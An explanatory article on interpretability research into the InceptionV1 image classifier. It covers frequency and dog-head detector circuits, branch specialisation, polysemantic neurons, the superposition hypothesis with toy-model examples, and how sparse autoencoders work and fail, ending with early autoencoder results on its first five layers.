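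The researchers wanted to know whether these detectors combined neurons that already had an orientation or created the orientation themselves. They approximated the weight from neuron k in the layer below, at position p, to detector n as

W_n[p, k] ≈ H_n[p] · h[k] + L_n[p] · l[k]

The lists h and l are the same for every detector and contain no negative values. The maps H_n and L_n show where h and l, respectively, excite or inhibit detector n. Feature visualisation produced fine detail for h and a smooth pattern for l. In tests with drawn patterns, both responded to frequency but little to orientation. The two maps were close to opposites, so high frequencies excited a detector where low frequencies inhibited it. A detector's orientation therefore comes mainly from how h and l are arranged.

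InceptionV1's bottleneck forces the weights through a small number of channels, which might make two clean factors more likely. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge this, but they recovered similar factors in other networks without this bottleneck.

The network seems to use these detectors mainly to find the edges of objects. Of the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the largest weights from them, eight help to detect boundaries. One of these, 3b:345, detects vertical boundaries. It responds to changes in frequency across a vertical line, whichever side is sharper, and to edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines. An ordinary edge detector would respond to some of these boundaries, but 3b:345 can combine several weak signs of a boundary between objects.

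### Dog heads facing left and right

Skeptics found curve detectors easier to accept than detectors for whole objects. Olah addressed this doubt with 4b:409, a neuron that seems to detect dogs' heads. Photographs alone could not rule out that it detected snouts or a kind of fur found only on heads. But its feature visualisation contained a snout, eyes and fur arranged like a head, so the neuron is less likely to be a simple texture detector.

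Olah and colleagues describe a circuit for dog heads that spans four layers. Over three of them, the network keeps separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads. The pathways inhibit each other at each step, which sharpens the difference between them. A later neuron gets positive weights from both, so it responds to a dog's head facing either way.

The positions of the parts matter too. Neurons for a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side of the neck. Where the two pathways join, their positive weights extend from the centre in different directions, so that the snouts end up in the same place. The network could have achieved some of this by responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, and the researchers were surprised that training had produced something more exact. Dog parts also influence the later neurons through more direct connections that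 bypass the two pathways.

Olah reports one direct test of the circuit's effect on behaviour, in which removing the detector for a right-facing head and neck caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. Tuning curves cannot show such an effect, because a neuron can respond reliably to something without affecting the network's classifications.

### Why curves share a branch

Voss and colleagues report in *Branch Specialization* that all 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b are in the 5×5 branch, which has only 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. These 30 include the curve detectors and the neurons for circles, spirals and S-shapes. In mixed3a, the 5×5 branch has only 32 of the 256 neurons, but it contains all nine that distinguish black and white from colour.

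If neurons landed in branches at random, the chance of this pattern would be roughly (1/5)^30, or about 1 in 10^21, for the curves and (1/8)^9, or about 1 in 10^8, for the colour detectors. These figures somewhat overstate the evidence against chance. Curve neurons share many inputs, so their positions are not 30 independent events, and the researchers probably noticed the pattern before calculating its odds. Chance would still be a poor explanation for the curves after any reasonable correction.

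Filter size is a better alternative explanation, since the 5×5 branch has the widest filters and might suit large curves. Voss and colleagues reply that mixed3a and mixed3b are neighbouring layers with similar features, yet the 5×5 branch in mixed3a has no curve detectors and the one in mixed3b has no colour detectors. This shows that filter size cannot be the whole explanation, though it may have influenced where the curve detectors formed.

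One hypothesis is that branch specialisation reinforces itself during training. If the first part of a branch begins to form features that help build curve detectors, the second part becomes more likely to form curve detectors, which in turn makes those earlier features more useful. In mixed3b's 5×5 branch, everything passes through 32 bottleneck channels, so features that can share those channels have an advantage.

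Branches may also reveal a division that exists without them. Voss and colleagues analysed the weights between the first two layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches, and found that the split between colour and black and white accounted for the most variation in how neurons connected. AlexNet's first layer has two branches, and training repeatedly produces the same split between them, even on photographs of places. The evidence for deeper layers was less complete in 2021, partly because the researchers had no full taxonomy for those layers. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, has since reported examples from mixed4a to mixed4e.

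### The same features in other networks and in brains

Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network. They called this evidence anecdotal. A convincing comparison would need to show what each neuron detects and that the same circuit produces it in each model.

The work on high-low frequency detectors comes closer to that standard. Schubert and colleagues found these detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a residual network, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. In AlexNet, InceptionV3 and the residual network, they also recovered the detectors' high- and low-frequency components from the weights. However, all of these are convolutional networks, and the main comparisons used models trained on ImageNet. An AlexNet trained on images of places contained some candidate detectors,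 but the researchers were less certain about those.

Signs of a link with brains predate the 2021 article. Entezari and Bair (2019) started from blur-selective cells in the macaque cortex and looked for similar units in AlexNet. They found a prominent group that responded to boundaries between sharp and blurred regions. This is evidence that the feature exists in AlexNet, but leaves open whether the macaque cells respond to the same boundaries.

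In 2020 Olah and colleagues wrote that finding a feature first in an artificial network and then in biology would be extremely strong evidence that features recur. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) reported something similar in mice. Ding, Tran and colleagues recorded neurons while mice viewed 5,100 photographs, then trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response. They used this model to make 20 images per neuron that differed from one another as much as possible but still excited the neuron strongly, much like feature visualisation with a diversity term.

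Many of the neurons' receptive fields had two parts, one that responded to almost any crop of a particular texture and one that required a fixed pattern. When the researchers checked this by showing the images to the same mice, images with both parts produced 86% of the response to the original varied images, compared with 31% for images that used texture throughout. In about 77% of neurons, the texture part preferred higher frequencies than the fixed part. When the researchers filled the two sides of object outlines with stripes, the modelled neurons almost always preferred an image with a boundary, most often one where the frequency changed.

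Ding and colleagues say that this closely parallels high-low frequency detectors. They tested the two-part structure in living animals, so it is well supported, but they ran the stripe experiment only in the model. The parallel is incomplete. Replacing a mouse neuron's fixed pattern with random patches of photographs reduced its response to 55%, so the exact pattern matters. In InceptionV1, by contrast, the low-frequency component responds to smooth patterns much more generally.

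## Neurons with several meanings and the superposition hypothesis

Researchers could trace the circuits for curves and dog heads because they knew what the neurons connected by each weight responded to. Many other neurons in InceptionV1 are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated. Olah and colleagues considered these neurons a major challenge to explaining the network by tracing circuits.

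*Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* points out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. In the curve circuit, a positive weight between two detectors has one obvious purpose, but here the weight might be useful for only one of the 25 pairs of meanings, and the other 24 connections might be side effects that other weights cancel out. Even a complete list of each neuron's meanings would not show which pair each weight is for.

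### Cats and cars in one neuron

The best-known example is 4e:55, which first appeared in *Feature Visualization* in 2017. Images optimised for this neuron with a diversity term showed cats, foxes and car bodies, which the researchers took as a sign that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network. In 2020, Olah and colleagues described the same neuron as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

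Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that the neuron responds to something cat faces and car fronts have in common, because the feature visualisations contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and not some subtle shared pattern. If the neuron needed only two round shapes side by side, for example, adding whiskers during the optimisation would not have increased its activation.

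This is a good argument against the idea that the neuron responds only to a shared pattern. It is less convincing against the idea that the neuron responds partly to a shared pattern and partly to details of cats or cars, because it does not measure how much each part of the images contributed. In a 2026 essay quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata, who worked on the 2020 essay, argued that the field misread its main evidence for superposition.

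Whether two things are "unrelated" is also a matter of judgement. A neuron may respond to dogs' heads facing either way. The two views look different, but Olah and colleagues don't count the neuron as polysemantic because both are dogs' heads. High-low frequency detectors respond to both feathers and watermarks, which confused the researchers at first. Someone who had never thought of frequency boundaries could easily have called these neurons polysemantic.

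### A car feature spread over dog detectors

Mixed4c contains a neuron that detects cars. It responds to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that seem to be mainly dog detectors, rather than keeping it in a dedicated car detector.

Olah and colleagues concluded that polysemantic neurons are in some sense deliberate, because the network had already separated cars from dogs and then mixed them again one layer later. They called this superposition and suggested that it frees neurons for more important tasks. A later layer can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as they do not appear together. For example, a car might excite several dog neurons in a combination that no dog produces.

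The circuit is fairly direct evidence that a feature can lie along a direction that doesn't match any single neuron. It is weaker evidence that the layer represents more features than it has neurons, because nobody had counted the features.

### More features than dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume, Olah and colleagues (2022) tested the superposition hypothesis in networks small enough to understand completely. They trained the networks on artificial data, so they knew in advance what the features were.

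Each input is a list of n numbers, which give the strengths of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + … + x_n W_n

x'_j = max(0, W_j · h + b_j)

Here W_j is the direction that represents feature j, and b_j is a bias. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x', with more weight on features the researchers designated as more important.

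If only feature i is active, the network's reading of another feature j is

x'_j = max(0, (W_j · W_i) x_i + b_j)

The dot product W_j · W_i measures the interference between the two features. It should be zero, so any other value is an error. For directions of length one, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, which is zero when they are at right angles. But an m-dimensional space has room for only m directions that are all at right angles to one another.

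Without the ReLU, the network gains nothing by representing more than m features. Its loss then behaves roughly like

Σ I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ I_j (W_j · W_i)²

where I is a feature's importance and the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. Representing another feature reduces the first sum, but any overlap increases the second, whether the overlap is positive or negative. The best solution is to keep the m most important features and drop the rest. A ReLU changes this because it turns negative readings into zero, so negative interference costs nothing when only one feature is active. A slightly negative bias can also remove small positive interference.

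### Five features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has to store five equally important features in two dimensions. It can represent them as unit vectors pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, with neighbours 72 degrees apart. The dot product is then cos 72° ≈ 0.31 between neighbouring features and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 between the other pairs. With no bias, the network's readings are as follows.

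| Active features, each at strength 1 | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, the ReLU removes the interference with features 3 and 4, but the two neighbours get false readings of 0.31. A bias of −0.31 would remove these too, but it would also reduce the correct reading to 0.69. Longer directions can correct that reading when the feature is at full strength, but weak activations still come out too low or disappear. Training produces a compromise with a slightly negative bias and slightly longer directions.

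Combinations of features cause more serious errors. Features 1 and 3 add up to a vector that points along feature 2, so feature 2 reads as the strongest even though it is absent. Half of the ten possible pairs produce this kind of error. When all five features are active, their vectors sum to zero.

The pentagon is therefore useful only if each feature is rarely active. If each feature is active 10% of the time, about 80% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one. The share is 98% if each feature is active 1% of the time, and 16% if each is active half the time.

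When only one feature is active, at full strength, the pentagon's squared error is 2 × 0.31², or about 0.19. If the network gave two features their own dimensions and dropped the other three, the average error would be 0.6. If it placed four features in two opposite pairs and dropped the fifth, the average would be 0.2. This last arrangement is nearly as good as the pentagon and fails for fewer combinations of features, so it should do better when features are somewhat more common.

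Elhage and colleagues found the same order when they trained a network on five features of varying importance. When the features were always active, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. At 80% sparsity (each feature was zero 80% of the time), it stored four features in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. The arrangement changed abruptly, which the researchers compare to phase changes in physics.

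They also measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length one and the sum includes feature i itself. In the pentagon this is 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 0.4, so the five features together use up the two dimensions.

A real layer has many more dimensions, which makes interference easier to tolerate. Two random directions in a 480-dimensional space, the size of mixed3b, typically have a dot product of about 0.05 in absolute value. The number of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A network can't necessarily use them all, because if each feature is active at a fixed rate, adding features also increases the number active at once. Elhage and colleagues show that, at a fixed level of sparsity, the number of recoverable features can grow only in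 proportion to the number of dimensions.

### From directions to neurons

This network shows superposition, but we can learn little about neurons from it. Rotating every W_j by the same angle leaves the readings unchanged, so the axes of the compressed space have no special status. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the compressed layer. The ReLU acts on each axis separately, which favors features that line up with neurons.

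With ten features and five neurons, each represented feature had its own neuron as long as features were active at least about half the time. When each was active 4% of the time or less, every feature had its own pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so each neuron helped represent four features.

The researchers then trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. The straightforward method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so it would handle only 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, the network computed approximate absolute values for more than 20. So superposition can support at least some calculation as well as storage.

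At intermediate levels of sparsity, the same network contained both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. Many neurons had one feature with a large weight and others with small weights, so their strongest activations would nearly all come from a single feature. The experiments on 3b:379 would have had trouble detecting such weak second meanings.

Elhage and colleagues argue that the results also fit InceptionV1, where polysemantic neurons become more common in later layers. Rarer features should be more likely to share neurons, and a later-layer feature such as a floppy ear is rarer than an edge. This is suggestive, but people also find later features harder to name, which could make more of the later neurons look polysemantic.

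### Superposition and polysemanticity are different things

Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is one possible explanation of it. *Toy Models* tests for superposition by checking whether the matrix WᵀW of all the dot products between features is non-invertible. If it is, no linear calculation can recover every feature exactly from the activation vector.

Superposition can occur without polysemantic neurons. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model, have no special axes that would count as neurons, but Elhage and colleagues note that they can still hold more features than dimensions. A layer could also hold more features than it has neurons when the features are closely related, such as many neighbouring curve orientations, and few people would call its neurons polysemantic.

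The reverse is also possible. Suppose a layer of two neurons represents a cat as (1, ½) and a car as (½, 1). Both neurons respond to both objects, but there are only two features in two dimensions. A later layer can therefore calculate the strength of the cat feature exactly as 4/3 × (a_1 − a_2/2), where a_1 and a_2 are the two activations. This formula, which has no equivalent for the pentagon, gives 1 for a cat, 0 for a car and 1 for both together.

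*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) likewise treats superposition as one form of polysemanticity. Another possible cause is chance. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports that Lecomte and colleagues proved that random starting weights can assign several features to one neuron even when there are more neurons than features. As a rough illustration, if 100 features each landed on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs would share a neuron. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that, in the same work, such overlaps could also result from penalties that encourage sparse activations or from noise in the neurons.

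The inputs that activate a neuron may also have something in common. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) raises this problem for language models, where a neuron that seems to respond to several concepts may be responding to one word with several senses. Similarly, the inputs that activate 4e:55 could share a visual pattern.

### What would tell the explanations apart

Attribution could test whether 4e:55 responds to something that cat faces and car fronts have in common. If it does, many of the same neurons in mixed4d should excite it in both cases, and removing the shared pattern from the images should weaken both responses. If separate sets of neurons excite it, that would count against a shared pattern but wouldn't distinguish superposition from chance.

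Retraining the network from different random weights would help distinguish superposition from chance. Chance should produce different groupings each time, but superposition could repeat the same ones, because correlations between features strongly influence which of them overlap in the toy models. Finding neurons that respond to both cats and cars in many networks would therefore be evidence against chance, though a pattern shared by cats and cars could also explain it. Widening the layer would be a weaker test, because both superposition and chance collisions should become less common.

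The most direct evidence for superposition would be a layer with more independent features than neurons. Reading features from such a layer should also give errors for some combinations, as with features 1 and 3 in the pentagon. Showing that features add together is not enough, because they also add in the two-neuron example, which has no more features than neurons. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reports that a vision transformer's activations for an elephant and for a pink ball add up to roughly its activations for an image of both, and calls this additivity "superposition".

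Counting features requires a way to find them, and there is no known list of InceptionV1's features to check the results against. Elhage and colleagues left a statistical test for superposition as an open question, but they suggested searching a trained network's activations for a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Sparse autoencoders do this kind of search.

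## How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders developed from a model of animal vision. About twenty years before polysemantic neurons became a research topic, two vision scientists studied the statistics of photographs to try to explain why neurons in the brain respond to edges.

### Sparse coding of images

Simple cells, a type of neuron in the primary visual cortex of mammals, each respond to an edge or stripe at a particular place, orientation and scale. In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, showed that similar filters appear when a computer searches for a sparse description of photographs. They treated a small patch of an image, I, as a weighted sum of patterns called basis functions, φ_i, and looked for the patterns and weights that minimise

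E = |I − Σ a_i φ_i|² + λ Σ S(a_i)

The first term is the squared difference between the patch and its reconstruction. The second penalizes spreading the description over many patterns, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Olshausen and Field tried three versions of S, including the absolute value |a_i|, and got similar results with each. Their companion paper, *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (1996), notes that choosing the absolute value amounts to assuming that the weights follow an exponential distribution. The positive activations of the curve detector 3b:379 roughly follow such a distribution.

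For each patch, the computer adjusted the weights until the loss stopped falling, then used the remaining errors to improve the patterns. It learned 192 patterns from 16-by-16-pixel patches of ten photographs of the American Northwest. Most of the patterns were small, oriented stripes, much like the Gabor filters in the first layer of an image classifier. The match with biology was approximate, since the learned patterns were about 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for simple cells.

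Earlier attempts often used principal components analysis, which finds perpendicular patterns that account for as much variation as possible. It depends only on correlations between pairs of pixels, which aren't enough to distinguish a line from a blur of the right size. Its patterns therefore spread over the whole patch and mostly look nothing like the receptive fields of simple cells.

A set of 192 patterns is too small to span all the dimensions of a 256-pixel patch. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, considered codes with more patterns than the input has effective dimensions. The patterns in such a code overlap, and many combinations of them can build the same patch. The sparseness penalty favors combinations that use only the patterns needed to represent the patch.

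### From pixels to activations

The same method applies to a network if an activation vector replaces the patch. According to the superposition hypothesis, an activation vector is a sum of a few feature directions from a large set, so the same equation describes it. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes the search for a network's features as equivalent to Olshausen and Field's problem.

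Klindt and colleagues cite a result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. If at most K of N features are active at once, they can be recovered from M neurons when M is larger than a constant times K log(N/K). If we ignore the constant, a layer of 480 neurons with 3,840 features could have about 150 active at once, though this figure only indicates the scale. The result also assumes that the feature directions are already known, whereas here the researcher has to learn them from the same data.

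Olshausen and Field found edges without any neural network, so an autoencoder trained on an early layer might find edges because photographs contain them, whether or not the network uses them. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) raise the same problem for text in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They address it by checking how each feature affects the network's output, which the autoencoder never sees during training. In InceptionV1, the weights to the next layer can serve the same purpose.

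### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after passing it through an intermediate code. In a sparse autoencoder, the code usually has more entries than the input, but only a few are active at a time. For an activation vector x from a layer of n neurons, Bricken and colleagues compute m feature activations f and a reconstruction x̂:

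f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = b_d + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_m d_m

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a learned bias b_d, takes m weighted sums, adds a second bias b_e and sets negative results to zero. The second line is the decoder, in which each d_i is the direction of one SAE feature. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to reduce the average of

L = |x − x̂|² + λ (f_1 + f_2 + … + f_m)

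The ReLU has already removed negative values, so the sum in the second term equals the L1 norm of f, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The usual name for this term is the L1 penalty.

Without a constraint on the lengths of the directions, the autoencoder could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by keeping each direction at length one. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) instead lets the lengths vary and multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction. Gorton adopted this version for InceptionV1.

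The encoder and decoder have separate weights because the best weights for detecting a feature can differ from the direction that represents it. In the earlier example of a cat at (1, ½) and a car at (½, 1), the decoder direction for the cat is (1, ½), up to scale. The encoder weights that detect the cat without responding to the car are (4/3, −2/3), which are tilted away from the car. Bricken and colleagues found the same pattern in trained autoencoders, where features with similar directions had encoder weights that tilted apart. When Neel Nanda replicated their work on another small language model, the encoder and decoder weights of a typical feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.5.

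Olshausen and Field solved a new optimisation problem for every patch. A sparse autoencoder replaces this with a single step, which makes it practical to train on billions of vectors but less accurate. Klindt and colleagues report a proof that such a simple encoder can't always recover the best code. They also report that autoencoders with a larger encoder recover codes better. Bricken and colleagues consider the limitation an advantage, because a stronger method might find features that the network itself can't read. This seems right for a convolutional network too, since its next layer also uses weighted sums and ReLUs. However, the features an autoencoder can read aren't necessarily the ones the network uses.

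### Properties that occur together

An example with two neurons shows a side effect of the L1 penalty. Suppose an autoencoder has learned three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.707, 0.707), each of length one. It can reconstruct the vector (1, 1) perfectly in two ways.

| Code for (1, 1) | Feature activations | Error | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two directions | 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Third direction | 1.414 | 0 | 1.414 |

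The loss favours the third direction regardless of what the network was representing. Suppose the first neuron responds to curves and the second to short lines at right angles to them. Wheels and clock faces have both, so the activation pair (1, 1) is common. The autoencoder can then lower its loss by learning a feature for "curve with spokes", and the plain curve feature will not activate on wheels. All three features would look monosemantic in dataset examples, and their activations would not show that the network had stored only two properties.

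A feature for a combination takes the place of one that could have represented something else, so it should appear only if the combination is common enough. But sometimes a combination needs no extra feature. If the spokes never occur without a curve, the network produces only (1, 0) and (1, 1), and two features are enough to represent both. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) give L1 penalties of 1 and 2, while (1, 0) and (0.707, 0.707) give 1 and 1.414. Both pairs reconstruct the activations without error, so the lower penalty favors the second pair. The general curve feature then fails to fire for exactly those curves that have spokes.

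Researchers call this feature absorption because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one. It is hard to spot because the examples where the curve feature fires all show curves, so a person has to look for curves where it doesn't fire.

Absorption requires an encoder that differs from the decoder. To fire for (1, 0) and not for (1, 1), the curve feature needs encoder weights such as (1, −1). With "tied" weights, where the encoder has to use the decoder's directions, the curve feature would have an activation of 1 in both cases and the reconstruction of (1, 1) would be wrong. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tie the weights in their autoencoders and mention that this can prevent absorption, though they accept that it may worsen reconstruction. In the cat and car example, reconstruction would suffer because a tied cat feature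 would respond to cars.

Favoring sparsity can also cause the opposite error. In the pentagon from the toy models, features 1 and 3 add up to a vector along feature 2. The activations in the correct code sum to 2, but feature 2 alone can produce the same vector with an activation of 0.62. Any method that looks for the sparsest description will therefore report feature 2, even though only features 1 and 3 are present.

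### Shrinkage and the alternatives to L1

The penalty also distorts the strength of features. If a single feature is present with strength a, the autoencoder minimises (a − f)² + λf, and the best answer is

f = a − λ/2

With λ at 0.2, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.9, and any feature weaker than 0.1 comes out as 0. This is called shrinkage. Klindt and colleagues trace it to a property of L1 penalties that Robert Tibshirani described in 1996.

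The Gated SAE (Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) addresses shrinkage by computing which features are active separately from how strong they are and applying the L1 penalty only to the first computation. Another option is the JumpReLU, which sets values below a learned threshold to zero and passes larger ones through unchanged.

The TopK autoencoder drops the penalty. It keeps the K largest feature activations for each input, sets the rest to zero and trains on reconstruction error alone. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) trace the method to a 2014 paper by Makhzani and Frey and describe it as a common choice in recent work. Bozoukov used it on InceptionV1. Anthropic found that Gated and TopK autoencoders performed about equally well, and that both balanced sparsity and accuracy clearly better than the L1 version. Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, a guide to a widely used software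 library, lists JumpReLU as state of the art but harder to train.

None of these changes removes the incentive to merge properties that occur together. With TopK, a combination feature frees one of the K places for another feature. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) pairs JumpReLU with a penalty of tanh(4f) on each feature's activation f. The penalty levels off near 1, so strong activations are penalized hardly more than moderate ones, which greatly reduces shrinkage. But in the two-neuron example, the penalty is now about 2 for the separate code and about 1 for the combined one, so merging reduces it by half instead of 29%.

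### How many features to learn

The researcher chooses the number of features in advance, usually as a multiple of the number of neurons. Bricken and colleagues tried multiples, called expansion factors, from 1 to 256 on a layer of 512 neurons. Researchers have no accepted way to choose the right expansion factor, and an autoencoder with eight times as many features as neurons isn't evidence that the network has that many features.

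Larger dictionaries tend to divide features into more specific ones, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. In their language model, one feature for a type of encoded text became three and then many more as the dictionary grew. They suspect that there is an ideal set of fine-grained features, which a small dictionary summarizes. If they are right, the choice of size matters less. But a continuous property such as orientation has no obvious point at which the splitting should stop.

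Bereska and colleagues try to get a count that depends less on the size of the dictionary. They calculate each feature's share p_i of the total activation and define the effective number of features as

F = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

Five equally active features give F = 5, and a sixth that almost never fires adds almost nothing. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition, which is 2.5 for the pentagon. In toy models, this measure correlated closely with the known amount of superposition (r = 0.94). On a real network, the autoencoder's errors affect the measure. For example, F rises if the autoencoder splits one feature into three or learns "curve with spokes" as a separate feature.

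A feature is dead if its weighted sum is negative for every input. The ReLU then always outputs zero, and training can't revive the feature because small changes to its weights have no effect. Anthropic attributes dead features partly to the L1 penalty, which can push a feature's activations to zero before it has learned a useful direction. In Bricken and colleagues' main autoencoder, 168 of 4,096 features were dead, and another 292 fired on fewer than one input in a million.

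Anthropic's researchers had already tried to reduce the number of dead features by "resampling". At four points in training, they reset each dead feature to point towards an input that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. By April 2024, Anthropic's revised training method left fewer than 1% of features dead without any resampling. The 2025 version of the method adds a small penalty for features that don't fire, so that training can still adjust them.

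### Measuring the result

Researchers usually report three numbers. The first is the reconstruction error, normally scaled by the size of the activations. The second is the average number of active features per input, known as L0. The third is the loss recovered, which tests whether the reconstruction is good enough for the network to use. The researcher puts x̂ back into the network in place of x, runs the remaining layers and calculates

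(loss with layer set to zero − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with layer set to zero − original loss)

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one no better than deleting the layer scores 0%. Raising this score tends to increase the number of features active at once, as Anthropic's 2024 results for a one-layer language model show.

| λ | Active features per input | Normalised error | Loss recovered |
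|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6 | 3.1% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 38.7 | 6.6% | 96.4% |
| 10 | 20.1 | 13.1% | 91.4% |

These values of λ apply only to activations on the same scale. Doubling every activation multiplies the squared error by four but the penalty by two, so λ values from different papers can't be compared directly. L0 can be unstable. Anthropic describes cases where training twice as long with half as many features barely changed the error but cut L0 by 30%.

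Loss recovered tends to overstate the autoencoder's quality because it uses deleting the layer as the baseline, and deleting a layer does so much damage, especially in a classifier like InceptionV1. If every value in mixed3b is zero, the network gives the same output for every image, and its loss can't be below ln 1000, or about 6.9, when the classes are equally common. With a baseline of 6.9, an autoencoder that raises the network's loss from 1.2 to 1.8, a 50% increase, would still recover 89% of the loss.

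The errors may also be worse than their size suggests. Anthropic's 2024 update summarises an experiment by Gurnee on the language model GPT-2 small, in which reconstructions altered the model's predictions considerably more than random changes of the same size did. Autoencoders seem either to leave out information the network uses or to introduce errors in directions to which it is sensitive.

None of the three numbers measures whether a person can understand the features. Bricken and colleagues looked for a simple measure of this but found none that satisfied them, so they relied heavily on inspecting features by hand.

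### Convolutional layers

For a convolutional layer, it makes more sense to treat the activation vector at each position as a separate example and apply one autoencoder to all of them than to join the vectors from an image into one long vector, since the network already uses the same filters everywhere. For mixed3b, the joined vector would have 376,320 entries, and the autoencoder would have to learn the same curve separately at every position. When one autoencoder is applied at each position, the encoder is a 1×1 convolution, and each SAE feature produces a map of where in the image it fired, just as a neuron does.

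The autoencoder describes each position separately, so it can't learn a feature that consists of an arrangement across positions. One curve will also often activate the same feature at several neighbouring positions, because positions in mixed3b are 8 pixels apart and each has a receptive field 91 pixels wide.

ImageNet's training images give over 900 million vectors in mixed3b, but many are nearly identical, and this redundancy affects which positions are worth sampling. Bricken and colleagues list redundant data among the causes of dead features. Gorton took the vectors at 10 positions in each image and shuffled them.

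Most positions in InceptionV1 also have only small activations, for instance those in plain background. To avoid using too much computing time on them, Gorton sampled positions in proportion to the size of their activations. If 90 positions have activation vectors of length 1 and 10 have vectors of length 10, the 10 with longer vectors make up 10% of a uniform sample but 53% of this one. Statistics from such a sample, including L0 and how often a feature fires, therefore don't describe a typical position in a photograph. Subtle features that appear only at positions with small activations may also be harder to find.

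Near-empty positions cause a different problem for TopK, which allows as many active features for a patch of sky as for a bicycle wheel. If K is large enough for the wheel, meaningless features can activate on the sky, but reducing K to prevent this leaves too few features for the wheel. BatchTopK should suit images better because it fixes only the average number of active features over a batch of inputs.

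In InceptionV1, an autoencoder can be trained on a single branch of a layer or on the whole layer. The 5×5 branch of mixed3b has 96 of the layer's 480 neurons, so at the same expansion factor its autoencoder needs only one twenty-fifth as many weights. Gorton initially trained on this branch alone, assuming that a feature would normally stay within the branch whose filter size suited it best. Autoencoders trained on the whole layer later showed that many features are spread across branches. Even the feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weights there. A branch-specific autoencoder can still find real features, but it captures only part of any feature that extends into another branch, and may miss some altogether.

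## Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1: the missing curve detectors

In 2024, Gorton presented the first results of this work at a mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The paper covers the five layers of early vision. Gorton claims that the autoencoders find interpretable features that no single neuron shows, including curve detectors at orientations missing from the original ten neurons, and that they break some polysemantic neurons into simpler features.

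Gorton calls the paper a very early report and supports each claim with selected examples. Gorton thinks the examples reflect a general trend but does not try to demonstrate it, so the paper can show that such features exist but not how common they are.

### Training on five layers

Ten positions from each ImageNet image give about 12 million different activation vectors. Each autoencoder processed about five billion vectors, so each different one recurred several hundred times. In mixed3b, the 12 million are a little over 1% of the vectors available from the training images. A pattern that occurs at one position in a million would have appeared in only about a dozen different vectors if the sampling had been uniform.

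Gorton chose a separate expansion factor and penalty λ for each layer. The number of features below is the number of neurons times the expansion factor.

| Layer | Trained on | Neurons | Expansion factor | SAE features | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | whole layer | 64 | 2 | 128 | 0.0000001 |
| conv2d1 | whole layer | 64 | 4 | 256 | 0.000005 |
| conv2d2 | whole layer | 192 | 4 | 768 | 0.000005 |
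| mixed3a | 3×3 branch | 128 | 8 | 1,024 | 0.0000035 |
| mixed3b | 5×5 branch | 96 | 8 | 768 | 0.0000035 |

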